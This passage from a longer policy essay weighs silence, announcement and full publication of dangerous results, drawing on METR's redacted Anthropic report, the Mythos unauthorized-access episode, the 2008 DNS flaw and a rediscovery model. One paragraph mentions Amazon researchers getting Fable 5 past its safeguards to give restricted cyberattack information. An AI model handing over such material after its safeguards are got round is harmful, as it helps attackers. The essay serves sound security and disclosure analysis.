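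Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee, and said Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz had already endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

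This comes closer to a Streisand effect than anything in the earlier reviews, because the redactions prompted powerful people to ask for the missing material. But the material had not spread. Anthropic was still refusing to share it a month after METR published, and a confidential copy would go to a committee of MPs, not to the rival developers Anthropic was worried about. It is also unclear whether the redactions increased the total coverage. If Anthropic had published everything, reporters could have written about its computing power, its unreleased models and the possible bottlenecks in its research, all of which would have greatly interested both reporters and competitors.

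### Why some redactions become news

People care what is missing from a finding only if the finding itself matters. Byrne wanted the evidence because it bore on how fast AI was advancing and whether AI systems were helping to improve themselves. The bird-flu papers had also made news before anyone proposed redacting them. By contrast, the five passages missing in March came from a report whose conclusion METR supported.

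The missing part also has to affect whether readers can believe the conclusion. METR said in March that the redacted information had little influence on its views, but in November it said that the redacted evidence was among the most informative. A reporter needs no technical knowledge to understand the difference. Anthropic gave commercial reasons both times, so a commercial motive can't explain the reaction by itself. It did make the November redactions easier to criticise.

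Someone must also be willing to point out what is missing. In the bird-flu case, scientists and officials argued in public for months. METR was much less adversarial, since it had agreed to the terms and depended on Anthropic for access, but it had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its work. Without that right, many readers would have assumed the published evidence was complete. Urbina and colleagues removed their own material and had no dispute with anyone over it.

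The effects of these conditions are hard to separate, because the November assessment met all of them and the March review met almost none. An alarming finding with trivial redactions would be a better test. The August risk report comes fairly close, and Mowshowitz wrote mostly about its contents, but that is only one commentator.

Reporters also covered Anthropic's right to redact before METR had published anything under the new arrangement. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The new terms let Anthropic require narrow redactions but not block a report. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,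 emphasised in the headline that the company could not silence the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentioned the power to redact in its first sentence. Reporters may lose interest in such terms once they become standard, just as they rarely mention other companies' confidentiality agreements with their auditors.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors allow it to redact confidential information and to request delays in publication. Delays may attract even less attention than redactions, which readers can see in the published report, because nobody will notice that a report is missing if they didn't know it was due.

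## Does announcing a withheld result attract attackers to its holder?

Companies that disclose they have valuable secrets seem to attract more hackers, judging by American data from before the current AI boom. But no publicly known attack on an AI developer clearly began because the developer announced it was withholding something. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to a restricted Anthropic model on the day the company announced the model, but they belonged to a group that was already hunting for unreleased models.

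### How attackers differ from replicators

André Schrottenloher needed only published papers and his own expertise to match Google's circuits. An attacker tries to skip that work by taking the result from whoever has it. The attacker might steal a file, bribe an employee or threaten someone who knows the method. Gidney has this worry about proving that you hold a secret. Unlike replicators, who mainly need to know that a result is possible, attackers also need to know who has it, and a developer that announces a withheld result identifies itself.

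The kind of result affects who is in danger. A thief who wants weights has to get at the computers that store them, but people can reveal a method in conversation, so those who know it are targets too. Google named the researchers in its paper on its circuits, while Anthropic and OpenAI named none of the staff who found the cryptographic weaknesses. Withholding the names probably wouldn't stop an intelligence service from identifying them, but it might stop a criminal.

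Other people who mean harm use the announced idea to develop their own version without the details. They don't care who holds the original, and they don't have to match it, since a cruder version may be enough. The announcement is an attention hazard in their case because it draws their attention to the idea.

Thefts are harder to count than replications. Schrottenloher and the Brown students published their work, but a thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never notice. So the lack of known thefts after an announcement is only weak evidence that nobody tried.

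### Companies that mention trade secrets

The most relevant statistics come from ordinary American companies. *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches* (Ettredge, Guo and Li, 2018) compared companies that said in their annual reports that they had trade secrets with companies that did not. Mentioning a trade secret reveals that it exists but not its content, much like announcing a withheld result.

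Diepenbrock (2018), in *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds*, describes a study of 7,462 companies from 2007 to 2015 that included 591 publicly known breaches. Mentioning trade secrets in an annual report raised the probability of a breach by more than 30% on average. About a third of the reports mentioned them, according to the American Accounting Association. These figures imply that mentioning trade secrets raised a company's yearly risk of a known breach from roughly 1.3% to 1.7%, or about one extra breach a year for every 250 such companies.

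The association could arise because companies with better secrets are more likely both to mention them and to suffer a theft. Ettredge and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing similar companies, and by comparing the same company in different years. The association held in both tests and several others. But a company may start mentioning trade secrets in the same year that it develops something worth stealing. Hackers could hear about that from the news or a former employee, and few of them can have got the idea from reading annual reports.

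The association was stronger for younger companies and those with fewer employees. One possible reason is that hackers hadn't heard of these companies before. If so, an announcement should matter much less for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which hackers already know about. Ettredge instead suggested to Diepenbrock that young companies concentrate on growth and have less time and money for security. In that case, a well-known developer with weak defences could face the same added risk. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

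### Vaccine companies in January 2020

A criminal case from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic provides better evidence about timing. In July 2020, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers who they said had worked partly for China's Ministry of State Security. The indictment described how the pair had looked for weaknesses in the networks of biotech companies. FDAnews' *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* gives the dates:

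| Company's location | What was public | When the hackers allegedly probed it |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | It had announced vaccine research about a week earlier | 25–27 January |
| Massachusetts | People knew it was researching a vaccine | 27 January |
| California | It had announced its research a day earlier | 1 February |

Claims Journal (2020) reports that Moderna confirmed the FBI had told it about suspected reconnaissance by hackers accused of links to China. China denied that hackers linked to it had targeted the company. DW's *US charges Chinese hackers with targeting COVID-19 research* notes that the indictment did not indicate whether the hackers had obtained any of the research.

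The companies had said what they were working on without publishing their data, which resembles announcing a withheld result. The one-day gap in California suggests that the announcement probably played a part. However, the prosecutors chose which incidents to describe, and they had many to choose from, since the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges that the pair's campaign lasted more than ten years and targeted hundreds of victims.

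The pandemic had also made any vaccine research worth stealing, so the hackers probably wanted it already and used company announcements to find out who was doing it. If the allegations are true, publicity influenced which companies they attacked, but probably not whether they attacked at all.

### The al-Qaeda memo

We rarely learn from attackers what caught their attention. One exception is a 1999 message by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, which supports the claim that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the group's biological weapons programme. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point, the message came to light after the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul following the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said they had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atif,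 who ran al-Qaeda's military committee.

One of the files was a message from al-Zawahiri to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, listing points from a book al-Zawahiri had been reading about biological weapons. He wrote that, dangerous as these weapons were, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its many warnings about how easy they were to make. The two men started their programme the following month.

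The message is unusually good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no apparent reason to mislead him. He didn't specify which warnings he meant, but one may have been a television interview in November 1997 in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten Washington. A photograph of Cohen holding the bag was reportedly found in Afghanistan.

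George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, instead thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, al-Qaeda had a committee for such weapons from the early 1990s, before Cohen went on television. These accounts are compatible if the American warnings turned an existing interest towards biological weapons in particular.

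The warnings did not give al-Qaeda the ability to make the weapons. Its programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist failed to get the materials he needed. His successor had to abandon the laboratory in late 2001. A small group with little money and no expertise can take up an idea and fail to carry it out, much like the people on anonymous forums who discussed misusing GPT-2.

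The memo concerns public alarm, not withholding, and al-Zawahiri didn't try to steal anything from the Americans who had given the warnings. It shows that a warning can encourage a hostile reader to pursue the thing it describes, but not that keeping the details secret adds to that encouragement.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a closer match. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that could use it to find and fix such flaws. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It also published a long technical account of what the model could do. Anyone who wanted to steal the model could therefore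 read what it was good for and find the names of companies using it.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on 7 April, the day of the announcement, and had used it regularly since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The reports describe people running the model, not copying its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the second headline. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

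Despite the speed, the group's history suggests that the announcement didn't draw them in. The Next Web describes the forum as a channel for gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models, so its members didn't need a warning about cyberattacks to take an interest in one. The model's existence had also leaked earlier, when Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database. And Anthropic opened the model to its partners on 7 April, so the date can't be used to distinguish the effect of the publicity from that of a new opportunity.

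Withholding the model still mattered in one respect, because people who collect unreleased models would have had no reason to sneak access to one that anyone could use. But they seem to have wanted it because it was unreleased, whether or not Anthropic called it dangerous.

The incident also shows a risk of sharing a withheld model with defenders. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Tech Brew (2026) points out that the forum members had the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did. Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. China may have been able to, but he offered no evidence that it had.

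### Was China already inside?

According to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), the Trump administration had a similar suspicion in June, that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, and restricted Anthropic's newest models partly for that reason. Albergotti's source couldn't say which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access when discussing the restrictions with the company.

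The administration had other reasons for acting. That week Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to give restricted information about cyberattacks and that Amazon's chief executive alerted the government. In her account, officials suspected the Chinese-linked group of using the same weakness in Fable's safeguards. That would be misuse of a released model rather than theft of a withheld one. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

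FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates about a 20% chance that a China-linked entity obtained meaningful access to Mythos before the restrictions. Much of the uncertainty concerns a South Korean company that had access as an Anthropic partner, and FutureSearch thinks calling that company China-linked is highly questionable. If the suspicion was about this partner, whose access Anthropic had approved, there may have been no attacker.

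Even if the suspicion were correct, the timing wouldn't reveal much. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page listing the model's earlier announcements, shows that Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries before it released Mythos 5. An intruder in June could have been responding to the publicity in April or to the larger number of ways to gain access.

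### Attention from a state

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials were privately anxious about Mythos, an American model that they could not get and that they feared could become an offensive cyberweapon. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and an OpenAI model in September as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

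A spy chief's article about a model in a government journal doesn't show that he ordered anyone to steal it. A model that could find thousands of software flaws would also have worried him if Anthropic had released it to everyone. Withholding it may have added to the worry, because Chinese experts couldn't test the model and had to plan for the worst.

There are also signs of imitation. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes Chinese security companies and elite universities building their own AI agents and training specialists in response to Mythos and similar threats. ChinaTechNews is a trade publication, and the article has a dramatic tone and doesn't show that a full release would have made this work smaller or slower. If the account is right, these organisations took up the idea without having the model.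 They may have mainly wanted to defend themselves, though the same tools can be used to attack.

Attackers have so far done more with models they could already get. Martin describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates, that used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers used Claude for weapons work, and that Alibaba got training material from 151 million queries to it. This copying, called distillation, requires access to the model but not to its weights. So a developer that sells access attracts people who want to copy its work, even if it never announces that it is withholding anything.

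### The cryptographic weaknesses

Before the companies announced anything, officials feared that China would steal the cryptographic work, since VandeHei lists this fear among the things that prompted the NSA's warning. The fear seems to have come from the value of the work and doubts about the companies' security, which the companies largely police themselves.

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models. This makes sense because someone who stole the right model might repeat the search and find the same weaknesses, and perhaps others. The companies did not say when they made the changes, so we can't tell whether they acted as soon as they made the discoveries or because they expected the announcement to bring more attacks.

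Nobody had publicly reported an attempt to steal the findings by 6 December, but one day is far too short to mean anything.

### Cathedral and the limits of counting break-ins

A break-in at a company that withholds results isn't necessarily connected to the withheld results. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours.

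The intrusion shows that Anthropic was vulnerable, but not that withholding a result made it a target. It happened more than a month before the company announced the cryptographic weaknesses, and nothing suggests that Cathedral was looking for a withheld result. A security startup can get publicity by breaking into any famous AI company. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) emphasises the startup's connections to Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, but those connections aren't evidence of a motive.

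### Who learns something from an announcement?

Arguably, announcements hardly matter to the most dangerous attackers, because state intelligence services already watch every leading AI company. They have strong reasons to want the newest models whatever a company says about them, and some may know about a result before the public does. Both the decade-long hacking campaign that American prosecutors described and the heavy Chinese use of Claude fit this view.

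This is probably right about whether a state will target Anthropic or OpenAI at all, but it is less convincing about what the state will look for once it does. Even well-supported spies have limited time, and a company holds far more information than they can steal and understand. If a company announces that it has found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, spies could make that work their top priority. The vaccine case suggests that experienced hackers do use public announcements to choose targets, although small biotech companies were much easier to overlook than a leading AI developer.

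Announcements should matter more to people without an intelligence service, such as criminals and small political groups. Most of them couldn't run a stolen frontier model or carry out a difficult mathematical attack, but some could sell what they stole or demand a ransom for it. They would also find it easier to threaten a university researcher or a small startup than to break into a large company. A little-known team that announces a dangerous result may therefore increase its risk more than Google or OpenAI would, because nobody had a reason to look for the team before.

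News of a withheld result may also show insiders how valuable their access is. The people who discovered the result already know its value, but a contractor or an employee at a partner company may not.

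## When is announcing a withheld result better than silence or full publication?

Announcing a withheld result makes most sense when the people at risk can protect themselves without knowing the method and before someone else works it out. If only a few organisations can fix the problem, warning them privately is usually better. If attackers already have the method or will have it within days, the developer may as well publish. A simple calculation shows how these conditions trade off, and we can compare it with dates and measurements from a 2008 case, in which the discoverer of a flaw in the internet's naming system announced it without details.

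### A simple model of rediscovery

As an illustration, suppose n teams could find a withheld result, each at a rate of p per year. The expected wait until the first team succeeds is 1/(np) years. With invented values of five teams and a rate of 10% a year, that is two years.

An announcement may bring in more teams, and each may work faster because it knows that a solution exists. If the number of teams grows by a factor of a and each team's rate grows by a factor of b, the expected wait falls to 1/(abnp). With five times as many teams, each twice as fast, the wait is 2.4 months. With the hundredfold increase in searchers that Gidney thought possible, five teams would become 500, and the wait would be about a week even if none worked faster.

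Now suppose that defenders need a year to fix the problem once they hear about it, and that they are exposed from the time someone else has the method until they finish the fix. Full publication exposes them for 12 months. If the developer announces the result but withholds the method, others need 2.4 months on average to find it, so defenders are exposed for about 9.6 months.

Silence postpones the exposure by two years on average, but nobody works on a fix in the meantime. When another team makes the same discovery, defenders still need a year to fix the problem, and they can't start until they find out. If that team is a criminal group or an intelligence service, finding out could take a long time.

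Warning every defender privately, without anyone else hearing, gives the best result. Defenders then start at once, while other teams still need two years on average.

| What the developer does | Average wait until someone else has the method | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | None | 12 months |
| Announces and withholds, with 100 times as many teams | 1 week | 11.8 months |
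| Announces and withholds, with 5 times as many teams, each twice as fast | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |
| Warns every defender privately | 2 years | 2.6 months |
| Stays silent | 2 years | 12 months or more, starting later |

If others discover the method at a combined rate of r per year and the repair takes D years, the average exposure after a warning is D − (1 − e^(−rD))/r. When others find the method quickly, this nearly equals the repair time minus the average wait for discovery. The full formula matters more for the private warning, where the average wait is longer than the repair but another team may still find the method in the first year.

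### What changes the ranking

Announced withholding helps most when the repair is quick. If defenders needed a month to make the repair, they would be exposed for five or six days on average, compared with a month after full publication. If they needed five years, announced withholding would shorten their exposure by 2.4 months out of 60.

Full publication can be better if the details help defenders. In the main example, it would be better if knowing the method let defenders finish in nine months instead of 12. If the announcement attracted 100 times as many teams, the details would only have to save defenders a little more than a week.

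Silence can be better if the vulnerable system will soon go out of use. With these numbers, silence causes less exposure than the announcement as long as everyone stops using the system within about two years, even if nobody ever notices that an attacker has found the method. Silence is also better if defenders can't do anything, because the announcement would only help others find the method sooner.

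The model probably exaggerates how much an announcement speeds up rediscovery. It treats every newcomer as equal to the existing teams, but the first person to match Google's circuits was an expert who already knew the subject, not one of the more than 100 people who joined the contest. It also gives each team the same chance of success on the first day as on any other, but the students who copied GPT-2 needed months. On the other hand, it leaves out theft and leaks.

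### How quickly do people find the same flaw?

Estimates of the discovery rate for software flaws vary widely. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a RAND study of one group's collection of secret software flaws. The chance that someone else would independently find a given flaw was 5.7% in a year and less than 1% in the first 90 days. At that rate, discovery would take about 17 years on average. Even if an announcement made discovery ten times as fast, defenders who needed a year to respond would be exposed for only about three months on average. But the collection was small and may not have been typical.

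In a larger dataset of more than 2,600 flaws, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found in *Taking Stock* that 12.7% had been discovered by more than one party. The share ranged from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for its Android phone software. For these two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure. This doesn't fit a constant rate of rediscovery, and suggests that people often look for the same kind of flaw at the same time.

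AI tools have made it more common for several people to find the same flaw independently. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, get reported more than once. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, by the blogger jefftk, describes a Linux flaw that a second person reported nine hours after the first. According to Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same flaw with AI on the same day. Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware, and the project now treats them as public.

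That policy makes sense for flaws that anyone can find with a publicly available model. A result from an unreleased model may be much harder to reproduce at first, but could become easy for many people at once when a similar model comes out. The expected time until someone reproduces it would then depend more on how soon that model comes out than on how many people had heard the announcement.

### The internet's naming system in 2008

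The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.net into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make DNS servers store false addresses. An attacker could use this to send people who typed their bank's correct domain name to a fake website.

*Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) explains how the attack worked. The attacker asked a DNS server about many made-up names in the same domain, so the server had to query another server about each one. The attacker then flooded the first server with forged replies. It accepted the first reply with the right identification number, out of 65,536 possibilities, and one accepted forgery could redirect the whole domain. Kaminsky could do this in less than ten seconds.

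Kaminsky told a small number of people first. Engineers discussed the flaw and a solution at Microsoft on 31 March, according to *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study from the CERT security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT then contacted about 150 suppliers. On 8 July, the suppliers released their patches together, and Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed. He planned to give the details at a conference in early August and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly until then.

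| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Engineers meet at Microsoft |
| 8 July | Suppliers release patches and Kaminsky announces the flaw |
| 9 July | An engineer reports that someone may have worked it out |
| 21 July | Halvar Flake publishes a guess, and a company that knows the details confirms it |
| 23 July | Attack code becomes public |
| 30 July | CERT learns of confirmed attacks |
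| 6 August | Kaminsky gives his talk |

Kaminsky's secret lasted 13 days after the announcement, less than half as long as he had planned. It may not have lasted two days among specialists. On 9 July, Weimer (2008) passed on a "credible report" that someone had found the cause of the vulnerability from public information and didn't intend to publish it (*DNS vulnerability CVE-2008-1447/VU#800113*).

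Flake was an expert in taking software apart, but had done almost no work on network protocols. In *DNS Speculation* (2008), he wrote that he had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's guide to DNS, and thought his guess was "almost certainly wrong". The security company Matasano, which knew the real details, then posted a confirmation on its blog, which turned an outsider's guess into a known answer. Matasano soon removed the post and apologised, eWeek reports, but by then copies were available through Google.

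Flake had also argued that the request for silence was a mistake. If an average security specialist would need N days to work out the flaw, a clever criminal might need only N/4. Without public speculation, nobody learns what N is, and defenders may believe they have a month when they have a day. Flake invented the factor of four, but Weimer's report suggests he was right about the false sense of security.

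#### Did the announcement backfire?

Three days before Flake's guess, *Speculation* (Bejtlich, 2008) compared the request not to speculate to Barbra Streisand's lawsuit, because both invited the attention they were meant to avoid. The announcement probably led to faster discovery than silence would have. According to Edge, the flaw had gone undetected for around 25 years, and nobody published it during the 14 weeks of private preparation. An outsider found it less than two weeks after the announcement.

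But the patches came out on the same day as the announcement, and anyone who looked at them could see that the attack involved forged replies. The patches made servers vary a second number, called a port, so that a forged reply had to match the right one of up to four billion combinations. We can't tell how much of the speed was due to the patches and how much to publicity.

Compared with publishing everything on 8 July, withholding the details gained time that some defenders used:

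| Systems measured | Vulnerable at the start | Vulnerable around the time of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Home users (Faber) | 70% | About 47% |
| Servers (Faber) | 62% | About 45% |
| Austrian DNS servers | About 85% | More than two thirds |
| Systems tested on Kaminsky's website | 86% | 52% |

The 45% figure assumes that servers improved by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 in the second, as Faber's summary implies. The Austrian figures come from *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl and Kaplan, 2008), which also reports that unpatched servers still made about half of all DNS queries on 21 July. *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details* (Vamosi, 2008) reports that 52% of systems tested on Kaminsky's website on 24 July were vulnerable. People who test their systems are not a random sample, so the other measurements are more reliable.

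Public attack code appeared two days after the details leaked, and CERT had confirmation of attacks after nine. If Kaminsky had published on 8 July and attackers had moved at the same speed, the attacks would have begun around 17 July. The 13 days of secrecy therefore let roughly a fifth of the systems Faber measured get patched before the details came out. Faber concludes that 30 days would have been enough. By then most people who were going to patch had done so, and 20 to 25% of systems were still vulnerable.

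Publishing the details might have persuaded people to act faster. Bejtlich said advisers couldn't just tell executives to "trust Dan" and needed to weigh costs and benefits. In *Speculation*, Vixie (2008) replied by asking Bejtlich whether he would rather have had the whole attack published on the first day, when criminals could have used it before he could patch. Faber's data support Vixie, since servers improved at a steady 8 points a week, with no reported jump after the leak. A lack of detail therefore doesn't seem to have been holding their owners back.

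In *The DNS Vulnerability*, the security writer Schneier was surprised that the secret lasted as long as it did, because too many people knew it. He still rejected the idea that Kaminsky should have kept quiet, because Kaminsky had found the flaw by accident and there was no reason to think nobody else had found it or would.

A similar plan would probably gain less time now. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports an argument that the standard 90-day period for keeping flaws secret rests on outdated assumptions, including that the first person to find a flaw is probably the only one who has. Bagnall agrees that AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, but thinks this makes it more important for everyone to release patches at the same time. Replacing a weak cryptographic algorithm reveals less than patching a program, because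 the new algorithm doesn't show what was wrong with the old one.

### Do the details help attackers or defenders more?

The choice between announcing a result and publishing it in full depends on whether defenders need the details the developer would withhold. Shevlane and Dafoe give a framework for judging this. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could understand it, and how much else they would need to use it. They also ask how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

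Publishing a software flaw is often the best option, at least after the supplier has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can usually write the patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems, which many offices and hotels use to open every door with one key. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary one. Fully fixing the flaw meant replacing every lock. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

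They think AI research often resembles the locks more than the software, because AI can exploit social habits. Criminals once used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to deceive someone over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Detection doesn't always solve the problem either. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles their own detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

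People arguing about GPT-2 borrowed many of their ideas from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who recreated the model, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that researchers often withhold software flaws for only about a month. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When Salesforce released its own, he accepted that they were and argued that this made openness more necessary. Shevlane and Dafoe object that such arguments fit software, which programmers can usually patch, better than social systems, which are harder and more costly to change.

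A 2020 paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. This isn't a general argument for secrecy, because the paper leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress. AI has since made it much easier to find software flaws and make scientific discoveries, so attackers are now more likely to get the knowledge without anyone publishing it.

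Publication can also help defenders by alerting them to a danger, and an announcement can do that while keeping the method secret. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is useful only if defenders didn't already know about the danger. Most people who worried about propaganda could have guessed that a program that writes convincing text might produce it. A bank, however, can't guess that a particular algorithm has a hidden mathematical weakness, and once warned, it can switch to the new standards without seeing the attack. The case for announcing a result but withholding the details is therefore stronger for the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 than it was for GPT-2, provided that rediscovery takes long enough for people to switch.

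### What each option reveals

A developer has more choices than silence, a bare announcement and full publication:

| Option | What defenders get | What possible attackers get |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning to defenders | As much detail as they need | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Announcement with a fixed publication date | The name of the affected product and a deadline | A target now and the method later |
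| Vague announcement | A reason to hurry, with little guidance | Confirmation that a method exists |
| Proof without the method | Evidence that the danger is real | The same evidence, and perhaps a score to beat |
| Staged release | Weaker versions to study | The same weaker versions |
| Full publication | Everything | Everything |

Private warnings work well when a manageable number of organisations can fix the problem. Faber judged that the long private stage in 2008 added only minimal risk, although CERT contacted about 150 suppliers. CERT limited what it revealed by first finding out, without giving details, which suppliers made their own DNS software. It sent the technical information only later. But suppliers couldn't install the patches on everyone's servers, so someone eventually had to tell the public. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same limit after warning the US government, since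 nobody could privately contact every organisation that uses cryptography.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has tried announcing flaws with a fixed date for publishing the details. Willis (2025) describes a trial in which the team reports a flaw to the supplier and, about a week later, publicly lists the supplier, the product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires. The team publishes no technical details before the deadline, and if the supplier fixes the flaw in time, users get another 30 days to install the patch.

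Willis justifies the early notice by saying that a supplier's patch often doesn't reach users promptly. A chip maker may have fixed its software, but the phone companies that use the chip may not have passed on the fix. With early notice, those companies know to ask about a patch. Willis expects more public attention to unfixed flaws but doesn't think this will help attackers, partly because everyone already knows that complex software has flaws. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the change.

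Willis's argument works well for ordinary software, where news of another flaw is hardly surprising. It is weaker for a result that most experts thought impossible or many years away, because the announcement could change what they work on. Announcing a publication date may still reduce the incentive to rebuild the result, since people who want it for research or to prove a point can wait. It won't deter attackers, who benefit from having the method early.

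A fixed date is also hard to choose when the repair takes years. If Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to publish their methods in 90 days, attackers would have had them long before most organisations could change their cryptography. A date in the 2030s would be safer, but rivals might well find the weaknesses first. The companies gave no date. Their vague announcement reveals less to attackers than a Project Zero notice does, but defenders cannot know when the secrecy will end.

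A zero-knowledge proof, like the one Google published instead of its circuits, would make a vague warning more credible. But a proof needs a precise claim, which helps rivals. A proof is most useful when defenders doubt the warning and would otherwise do nothing. If they already believe it, as most seem to have done in December 2026, a proof gives rivals more information without changing what defenders do.

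Staged release suits models better than flaws or methods, because people who understand part of a mathematical attack may be able to work out the rest. Even with a model, the small version has to be similar enough to the large one for defenders to learn from it.

These options can also be steps in one process. Kaminsky and the suppliers began with private warnings, then announced the flaw, released patches and set a date for publishing the full details. Only the publication step went wrong, because the details came out before that date.

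### What silence costs

Silence avoids attracting more searchers, but it works only if everyone who knows the secret keeps it. Suppose 150 organisations know a result, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. In the model above, the expected wait until outsiders have the method falls from two years to six months, even if no other team works any faster. Telling only ten trustworthy people makes a leak much less likely, but those ten may not be able to protect anyone else.

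A leak can also damage trust in the developer. People who learn that a company knew about a danger and didn't warn them have reason to doubt its next reassurance and may assume it is hiding other things. They may lose less trust if the developer can show that it was using the time to prepare a fix.

If a developer keeps a result secret, only the developer and the people it tells can check how serious the result is or whether a proposed fix works, and the developer may be wrong about either. After the details of the DNS flaw became public, the programmer Evgeniy Polyakov tested a patched server and poisoned it in under ten hours over a fast local network. Kaminsky and the suppliers already knew that the patch made the attack harder but not impossible, but Polyakov's test showed other people how much protection they had in one realistic setting.
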